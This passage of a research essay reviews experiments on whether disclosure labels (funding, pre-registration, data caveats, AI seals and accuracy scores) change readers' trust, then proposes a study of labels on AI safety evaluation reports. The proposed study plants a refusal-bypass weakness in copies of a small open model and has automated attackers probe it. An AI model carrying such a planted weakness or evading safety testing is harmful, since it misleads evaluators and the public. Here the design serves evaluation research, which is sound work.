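The Dutch psychiatrists' indifference is more surprising because, after the ratings, they gave the statement that a drug company can influence study results an average score of 8.0 out of 10. The psychiatrists most suspicious of companies were no more likely than the others to mark down the trial with the disclosure. People can evidently believe that a fact matters and still not use it when they judge a particular study.

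### Were the sceptical doctors right?

Kesselheim and colleagues found their result worrying. According to a summary by the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, they thought that a trial's rigour should be the main reason to believe it, and that a disclosure should not override that rigour. Jeffrey Drazen, then editor-in-chief of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, agreed in an editorial, "Believe the Data". He argued that publicly funded researchers also have incentives, such as promotion, and that readers owe it to the patients who took part to believe the results and act on them.

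Rehman objects that if readers are supposed to ignore the funding, journals have no reason to print it. Readers also have reason to be suspicious, because company-funded trials more often favour the new treatment. The Incidental Economist adds that even when a trial looks rigorous, its abstract can't show whether the company may have withheld data, left unfavourable trials unpublished or hired a ghostwriter. If these problems are more common in company research, doctors are right to discount it, though nobody knows exactly how much. The article also warns that a few well-known scandals don't show how common the problems are.

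The second argument is stronger, because a summary can describe only the trial in front of the reader. If a company published only the best of three trials, even a doctor who recognised every sign of good design would be too confident. A funding line would at least remind the doctor of this possibility.

But a funding line is a crude reminder, because it applies equally to a company that published all its trials and one that hid two out of three. Kesselheim and colleagues recommend addressing the underlying problem through full reporting of results, open protocols and independent review of a trial's outcomes. Labels could tell readers whether a trial had these features, and doctors could then reserve their suspicion for company trials that lacked them. The experiment didn't test whether they would, since the team varied features such as blinding, length and sample size rather than openness.

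### Does a registered plan raise trust?

Pre-registration counts in a study's favor, so readers should trust a study more when it is labeled as pre-registered. Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings* with people who had published psychology articles. They reached 9,019 researchers by email, and 654 completed the experiment.

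All readers saw a description of the same invented study, in which people who had taken a large dose of caffeine made more mistakes on a visual puzzle. A few sentences about the author and the planning came before the description. In one version, the paper mentioned no documented plan. In another, the author had publicly posted the hypotheses and the sampling and analysis plans before starting. In a third, a journal had reviewed the plan and conditionally accepted the paper in advance, which makes it a Registered Report. The team also varied whether the author was a stranger or someone the reader had worked with. Readers then rated their trust in the results from 1 to 9.

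Afterwards, two questions checked whether readers had taken in the details about the author and the plan. Only 209 people answered both correctly, and the team's planned analysis used only those people. The averages below combine the versions with familiar and unfamiliar authors:

| What readers learned about the plan | Average trust, everyone | Average trust, those who passed the checks |
|---|---|---|
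| No documented plan | 4.9 (230 people) | 5.0 (128 people) |
| Plan posted publicly in advance | 5.3 (216 people) | 5.8 (24 people) |
| Journal reviewed the plan in advance | 5.2 (207 people) | 5.4 (57 people) |

The averages are higher with pre-registration, but the planned analysis was inconclusive about whether pre-registration made a difference. Field and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well different explanations predicted the data. Explanations without pre-registration predicted the data about 2.8 times as well as those with it, which the team considers too weak to support a conclusion. With everyone included, the ratio fell to about 1.4.

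A conventional analysis based on the published averages for all participants gives a more favourable answer. Trust was about 0.4 points higher with either kind of plan than without one (95% interval roughly 0.1 to 0.7), which would be statistically significant. The two methods differ partly because the Bayesian test also allows for much larger effects, which makes a small difference weaker evidence of an effect. Field and colleagues did not plan the conventional comparison, and someone who wanted pre-registration to work could choose it because its result is favourable. The team had registered its own plan, so readers know that the inconclusive result is the main one. On the best reading of the data, a registered plan may raise researchers' trust slightly.

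Just 11% of those who read that the author had publicly posted a plan passed both check questions, compared with 56% of those who read that there was no documented plan. The correct answer to the question about planning was "yes" for the first group and "no" for the second, so this gap would be expected if many people hadn't noticed anything about planning and answered "no". If so, some of those who passed in the second group may not have been paying attention either.

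Field and colleagues accept that their questions may have been confusing. They also placed a long description of the caffeine study between the sentences about planning and the questions, so readers had time to forget. Their earlier pilot, which used shorter and simpler descriptions, found extremely strong evidence that pre-registration raised trust. The pilot differed from the full experiment in several ways, but one plausible explanation is that readers miss a registered plan in a realistic text that they would notice in a short one. That would be a good reason to put such information in a separate label, in line with Jamieson and colleagues' advice that signals should be impossible to miss.

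Readers trusted the Registered Report no more than the version whose author had merely posted a plan, although outside experts had reviewed only the Registered Report's plan before the study began. The comparison is flawed because the posted-plan version named the Open Science Framework, a well-known website for sharing research materials, and readers may have trusted the name.

The version without a plan also differed from most papers without one, because it included a statement that the paper mentioned no plan. The experiment therefore compared a "yes" with something close to the "not done" field, and the difference between a "yes" and no statement at all could well be smaller.

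Some researchers may have had good reason not to be impressed. Field and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 pre-registered studies, none of which completely followed its plan. A psychologist who knew this could reasonably want to see both the plan and the paper before trusting either more.

### Does a sentence about the limits of the data help?

A plain sentence can tell readers how to interpret a result as well as how researchers produced it. *Physician interpretation of data of uncertain clinical utility* (Boudewyns, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) tested such sentences in three experiments using sales leaflets for cancer drugs. The leaflets showed preliminary or exploratory data, which cannot support firm conclusions about whether a drug helps patients. The sentences disclosed the data's limitations and uncertain implications for treatment.

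Citeline's *Pitching Drugs To Physicians* reports that the disclosures could lead doctors to assess the data more appropriately, but did not affect their overall view of the drug's benefits. The change in how doctors assessed the data is closer to better judgement than anything in the funding experiments. The FDA researchers knew the data were weak and were concerned that the leaflets would lead doctors to unsupported conclusions, so they had a standard for which answers were appropriate.

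A doctor who accepts that the data are preliminary, but thinks as highly of the drug as before, may prescribe it just as often. In the FDA's experiment with the diabetes drug, doctors also thought less of the low-rigour study without thinking significantly less of the drug. Doctors may judge the study and the drug separately, so that a sentence about the study mainly changes their view of the study. The sentence might do more if it explained what the study's limits mean for the drug's benefits, as in "These data are too limited to show whether patients live longer."

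O'Donoghue and Aikin, in *Industry Interactions at Medical Conferences*, likewise report that disclosing data limitations influenced clinicians' perceptions, as did the company representative's credentials. Caveats about data therefore appear to have some effect in more than one setting. They could still make readers too cautious. To rule this out, researchers would need to place similar caveats beside strong data and check that readers did not lose confidence in that data too.

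### What do researchers say they look for?

An easier way to study labels is to ask people which ones they would use. Soderberg, Errington and Nosek (2020), in *Credibility of preprints*, asked 3,759 researchers about preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Preprints don't have a journal's reputation behind them, so readers need other signs of quality. The survey listed 19 possible ones.

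A majority of respondents rated eight of the signs very or extremely important. One was information about conflicts of interest, and the others concerned openness, such as links to the data or the analysis plan, or independent checks of the authors' claims, such as whether someone else could reproduce the numbers. Most respondents gave little weight to anonymous comments or simple endorsements. In early 2020, very few preprint sites displayed any of the highest-rated signs.

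These preferences lend some support to labelling pre-registration and independent testing, but they aren't evidence that such labels would change anyone's judgement. Soderberg and her colleagues worked at the Center for Open Science, which promotes these practices, and more than half of the respondents were already very familiar with preprints. Respondents who disliked preprints put more weight than those who liked them on whether the paper had been submitted to a journal, so the same label may not persuade both groups.

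Choosing labels by survey is also risky, because people are poor judges of what influences their own behaviour. Respondents gave relatively low importance to how many others had read or recommended a preprint, but Soderberg and colleagues cite earlier work in which showing download counts beside abstracts changed which papers people downloaded. The Dutch psychiatrists said afterwards that funding mattered, but the funding line had no detectable effect on their ratings.

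### Which labels made a difference?

The experiments used different scales and questions, so their results can't be ranked precisely. Placed together, they suggest that the kind of information matters as much as whether it is good or bad news for the study:

| Information given to readers | Good or bad news | Readers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full description of a strong design, compared with a medium one | Good | 269 American internists | Odds of a higher prescribing score 3.07 times as great |
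| NIH funding, compared with company funding | Good | The same internists | Odds of a higher prescribing score about 1.9 times as great |
| Company funding and an author's ties, compared with no disclosure | Bad | The same internists | Odds of a higher confidence score 0.71 times as great |
| Company funding and authors' ties | Bad | 354 French general practitioners | No detectable effect on confidence |
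| Company funding and an author's ties | Bad | 393 Dutch psychiatrists | No detectable effect on credibility |
| A plan registered in advance | Good | 209 researchers who passed the checks | Inconclusive |
| Limits of preliminary data | Bad | Doctors reading cancer-drug leaflets | Better assessment of the data; same view of the drug |

The best-supported pattern is that doctors respond to a description of a study's design. This appeared in both the Kesselheim and FDA experiments, which used different drugs, doctors and definitions of rigour. Three experiments in three countries also provide fairly good evidence that funding disclosures have at most a modest effect on confidence in an abstract. The evidence on registered plans comes from one experiment that lost two-thirds of its data and a pilot whose results pointed more strongly in the same direction.

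In Kesselheim's experiment, NIH funding raised the odds of a higher prescribing score by a factor of about 1.3 compared with no funding line, and company funding lowered them by a factor of about 1.5. The intervals are wide enough that the two effects could easily be the same size, so these results don't settle whether bad news influences readers more than good news.

None of these teams used a badge or a grade. Field and colleagues told readers about pre-registration in a sentence instead. A badge would have been easier to notice, which might have prevented many of the failed checks, but it would not have shown how detailed the plan was. Kesselheim and the FDA gave doctors the kind of facts an expert might base a grade on, and left the grading to the doctors.

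Readers also differ in how credible they find the same trial. Dutch psychiatrists with research experience rated the vinquerine trial 0.6 points less credible than their colleagues did, while those who had recently been visited by a drug-company representative rated it 0.63 points more credible. These groups also differ in other ways, so the visits may not have caused the higher ratings. But the results suggest that doctors may have quite different levels of trust before they see a label.

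A disclosure that makes doctors more careful may reassure members of the public. The Incidental Economist cites studies in which patients trusted their doctors more after the doctors disclosed a financial conflict. Perhaps the patients took the disclosure as a sign of honesty. The article also notes that disclosures may not help people who volunteer for trials, because they can't judge how much a researcher's financial interest matters. A plain sentence explaining why the disclosed fact matters might prevent misplaced reassurance.

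### Did any label improve readers' judgement?

Kesselheim's experiment comes closest to showing good judgement by readers, because the doctors gave better trials higher ratings. A description of the methods helped them do this. The funding label lowered ratings by a similar proportion for strong and weak trials, so it didn't help doctors tell them apart. The label may still have brought their overall confidence in company research closer to the right level, but the experiment couldn't measure that because the trials were invented and their results were neither true nor false.

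The cancer-drug experiments offer better evidence for the label itself, because the disclosures shifted doctors' assessments towards what the weak data supported. Testing whether a label helps readers distinguish weak evidence from strong is harder and requires a way to score their answers.

Alister, Vickers-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *How do we choose our giants?*, studied what makes psychologists confident that a finding would replicate, meaning that another team repeating the study would get the same result. Unlike trust, this confidence can be checked against replication results, so researchers could use it to test design labels. They could take 50 published findings that others have already tried to replicate, show half of the readers labels describing how each study was done, and ask all the readers how likely each finding was to replicate. If the labels worked, readers who saw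 them would give higher probabilities than the other readers did to findings that had replicated, and lower probabilities to those that had not. If the labels raised all 50 probabilities by the same amount, they would only have made readers more trusting.

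## Do design labels change how readers weigh AI safety claims?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies pre-registration, held-out questions, independence or red-team access in an AI evaluation report and measures how readers respond. The closest studies test seals on AI products, accuracy figures for AI tools and disclosures about AI-written news. They suggest that a seal can raise trust, at least among people who trust its issuer, and that a simple quality figure can help people avoid bad systems. Neither result shows that a design label would help readers judge a claim such as "this model does not give dangerous help with biology".

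Many people in the field expect outside testing to reassure readers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), third-party evaluation can support purchasing decisions and "increase public trust".

### What people asked for in interviews

While building Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues interviewed people who work with test results. The number of interviews is ten in the paper's abstract and limitations section, but twelve in its introduction and list of participants. The interviewers asked participants what they were trying to decide and what information they needed, then had them think aloud while exploring the tool.

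Every policy participant wanted to know who had reported a result and whether it was the developer. Nearly all the technical evaluators and most of the policy participants wanted to know whether someone else could rerun the test. One policy participant called the amount of time the cards saved "huge."

These answers support a label for independence in particular, but the team recruited participants through its own network and asked them about its own tool. Three of the five people with policy roles also worked in government teams that run evaluations, so they knew far more than a typical official. The participant list includes no journalists and nobody whose stated job is buying AI for a company.

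Reuel and colleagues worry about "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a high score for complete documentation as proof of good testing. They warn readers that the two are different but accept that they can't fully prevent people from confusing them. Researchers can't learn how common this confusion is from interviews about what people want, but they could measure it by showing people a weak test with full documentation beside a strong test with incomplete documentation and asking which result they trust more.

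### Seals on AI products

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, asked 302 Swiss adults to rate two imagined uses of AI from 0 to 100. One was high-stakes, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and the other was low-stakes, such as recommending music. The participants then learned about the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss seal with 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. They rated the same two uses again, knowing that the AI had the seal.

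| Rating | Average before the seal | Average rise |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 4.6 |

All four increases were statistically significant, but no comparison group rated the AI twice without seeing a seal. People who have just read about a seal and are asked the same question again can easily guess what the researchers expect. Even with the seal, average trust in the high-stakes uses stayed below trust in the low-stakes uses without it.

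The label seems to reassure some people without addressing their concerns. In the survey, 214 people said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if it had a label, but only 167 agreed that this label addressed their concerns about AI, so at least 47 people said the former without agreeing with the latter. In separate interviews with 12 people, some warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 said that the criterion "fair user interaction" meant what they had expected.

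*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a pre-registered study, found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, although trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants wanted verification more than anything else a seal could offer, but they understood verification seals least. An AI developer could therefore meet that demand with a "verified" mark that readers may not understand.

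Choosing who issues a label may be difficult. Scharowski's interviewees wanted an outside body with no financial ties to the company, but interviewees in Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues' *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) were divided between self-certification and third-party certification. The labels in that study also drew people's attention to sustainability, so what a label covers may affect what readers care about.

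### Do people choose better with more information?

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing judgement rather than trust. Participants did three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. The researchers varied how many systems were poor and what participants could see about them. Some participants saw nothing, some saw each system's accuracy score, and one group saw that score and a second one for the quality of the system's data.

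People who saw only the accuracy score avoided poor systems much more often than people who saw nothing. They didn't hand over more decisions overall, so the score improved their choices without making them more trusting. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, but it shrank when most systems were poor.

With full information, participants avoided the poor systems but delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They did around 20% worse than if they had always delegated. The researchers tested full disclosure only where poor systems were most common, so the experiment doesn't show that the second score made anyone more cautious. An accuracy score also describes the product directly, while a design label such as "questions withheld from the developer" describes how far to believe a score. Participants also learned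 how good a system was after using it, which readers of safety claims seldom do.

More detail can also lower readers' trust while making them check sources more often. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod (2026) gave 40 people news articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust and subscriptions fell only with the detailed disclosure. Readers checked sources more often with either disclosure, and most often with the detailed one. If the one-line result holds in a larger sample, a short label could make readers more careful without lowering their trust.

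Readers may be no better at reporting what influenced them here than the Dutch psychiatrists were. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes a study of disclaimers on paragraphs of advice. Across 378 ratings, participants rated the disclaimers' influence at 3.25 out of 5 on average, but they generally found the advice credible regardless of disclaimer condition, with average trust of 3.94.

Labelling some reports may change how readers judge the unlabelled ones. *When Certification Backfires* found that after Airbnb certified some listings in Los Angeles, uncertified listings there lost revenue relative to listings in San Diego, where the programme had not launched. The loss was smaller where customers had other signs of quality. Labels could similarly hurt a small AI developer that does good testing but can't afford an outside audit.

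### Readers who already distrust the company

Many readers of AI reports lack the kind of training that helped the doctors in Kesselheim's study recognise a strong trial. A legislator's assistant with ten minutes to read a system card probably doesn't know why it matters that a developer filed its plan before testing. A journalist may know but has to fit the result into a headline, which can leave out the caveat. Corporate buyers can demand details before they sign, but they often mainly want to know whether the product suits a particular job.

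Many readers also have firm opinions about AI companies before they open a report. In Verasight's June 2026 poll of 1,690 American adults, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% said the rules AI companies had proposed for themselves were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% said they were mainly meant to protect the public. Eighty-nine percent supported requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before release. Asked whom they trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, 30% chose the US government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion.

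Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey in which 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do so, and 37% wanted each company to do so. Gallup (2026) has since found that attitudes towards AI became less favourable after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

The polls show that people like the idea of independent testing, but not whether readers would distinguish an outside group that wrote its own tests from one that reran the developer's. Prior distrust also makes a small response to a label harder to interpret. In the earlier example of a test that catches a danger half the time, a pass should lower a 20% suspicion to 11% if outsiders only reran the developer's test, and to about 6% if they added an equally good one of their own. If the label says they added their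 own test, a reader who thinks there is an even chance that they only reran the developer's should settle on about 8.6%. That response is sensible, even though the label changes this reader's estimate only about half as much as it would change a trusting reader's.

### Designing the missing experiment

The experiment needs safety claims that the researchers know are true or false. They could make 1,000 slightly different copies of a small open model and plant a weakness in 200 of them, so that certain kinds of prompt make those copies answer requests they should refuse. The requests could be harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. Automated attackers would test every copy, and the researchers would write realistic reports about the copies that passed. Each report would claim that the copy it describes refuses these requests even when users try to get around its safeguards.

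The tests would vary in all four design features:

| Feature | Stronger version | Weaker version | Badge that fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | The plan fixes the prompts, scoring and pass mark, and the developer publishes every run | The plan states only a general aim, and the developer publishes the best of three runs | "Pre-registered" |
| Held-out data | The developer has never seen the test requests or received scores on them | The requests stay out of training, but staff can read them and score earlier versions on them | "Held out" |
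| Independence | An outside group writes its own attacks | An outside group reruns the developer's attacks | "Independently tested" |
| Red-team access | Attackers see which safeguard blocked each request and make 3,000 attempts | Attackers use the public interface and make 30 attempts | "Red-teamed" |

Each of the four features has a stronger and a weaker version, which gives 16 kinds of test. Because the researchers planted the weakness, they can measure how often each kind of test catches it and calculate what a reader should believe when a model passes. With 200 flawed copies, a measured detection rate of 50% would be accurate to within about seven percentage points.

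Each reader would learn that one copy in five has the weakness and then read a report with a full methods section. A third of readers would see no label, a third would see the four badges, which are accurate for both strong and weak tests, and a third would see a form that describes each feature in one plain sentence, such as "An outside group reran the developer's attacks and wrote none of its own." All three groups would have the same facts available, so any difference in their answers would come from the label. A limit of about five minutes would imitate how busy people read.

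The readers would estimate the chance that the model has the weakness and then decide whether to approve its release, with their pay depending on the decision. A reader might start with $12, gain $1 for approving a model without the weakness, lose $11 for approving one with it, and keep the $12 by refusing. Approving then earns more on average than refusing only if the chance of a weakness is below one in 12, or 8.3%. A reader who correctly estimates the chance should therefore approve at 6% and refuse at 11%. If each person read several reports, the researchers could base the payment on one picked at random. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) describes a similar procedure for an experiment on lie detection with AI advice, in which a computer picked one transcript at the end and told participants whether they had judged it correctly.

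Journalists could instead write a headline and an opening sentence, which the researchers would check for any mention of the test's limits. Before reading, everyone would say how much they trusted AI companies, so that the researchers could see whether the labels affected sceptics differently.

### How many readers it would take

Suppose the researchers want to know whether the form changes the average estimate, compared with no label. They measure the size of the effect, *d*, in standard deviations of readers' estimates. With two equal groups, a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the total number of readers is:

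*N* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

For an effect of 0.2, this gives about 785. An effect of 0.2 is reasonable to plan for because the 9.1-point rise in Scharowski's study was about 0.3 standard deviations of the first ratings, and a proper comparison group might have reduced it.

The more important question is whether the form affects estimates differently for strong and weak tests. This difference, called an interaction, is the form's effect among readers of strong tests minus its effect among readers of weak tests. Each effect comes from half the readers, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one from the other doubles the variance again. Detecting an interaction of 0.2 therefore takes four times as many readers as detecting an overall effect of that size, or about 3,140. Including the group that sees badges raises the total to about 4,710.

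One experiment can vary all four features, because every reader contributes to the comparison for each feature. But testing four interactions calls for a stricter significance threshold, and dividing the 5% threshold by four would raise the required sample size from 3,140 to about 4,460. The researchers could avoid this increase by registering one interaction as the primary endpoint.

Researchers could probably recruit this many members of the public, but not this many legislators' staff or specialist journalists. At the response rate in Field and colleagues' experiment, recruiting 3,140 readers would take about 43,000 invitations. The study would need fewer people if each read one strong and one weak report. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, comparing the form with no label would take only about 785 people. However, people who read two reports may notice differences they would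 miss if they read only one, so the researchers should also do a separate analysis of responses to the first report each person read.

### Information or reassurance?

Here is how the results might look for independence, with the other features held constant. The figures are readers' average estimates of the chance that the model has the weakness:

| | Outsiders reran the developer's attacks | Outsiders wrote their own attacks | Gap |
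|---|---|---|---|
| Correct estimate | 11% | 6% | 5 points |
| Readers with no label | 9% | 8% | 1 point |
| Readers with a label that informs | 11% | 6% | 5 points |
| Readers with a label that only reassures | 6% | 5% | 1 point |

The informative label widens the gap by four points. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, this is an interaction of 0.2 standard deviations, which would take 3,140 readers to detect. The label that only reassures makes all readers less worried by the same amount, and their estimates are off by an average of three points instead of two.

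Averaged over both kinds of test, readers' estimates are 8.5% with or without the informative label. Researchers who measured only whether each label raised trust would conclude that the misleading label had worked and the informative one had failed.

The badges provide a check on the method because they are identical for strong and weak tests, so readers can't use them to distinguish the two. They could only widen the gap in how readers weigh strong and weak tests by prompting people to read the methods section more carefully. The researchers could look for this effect by measuring how long readers spent on that section.

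A label might also improve readers' estimates without changing their decisions, much as the cancer-drug disclosures didn't change doctors' view of the drug. A reader could correctly raise their estimate from 9% to 11% for a weak test and still approve the model.
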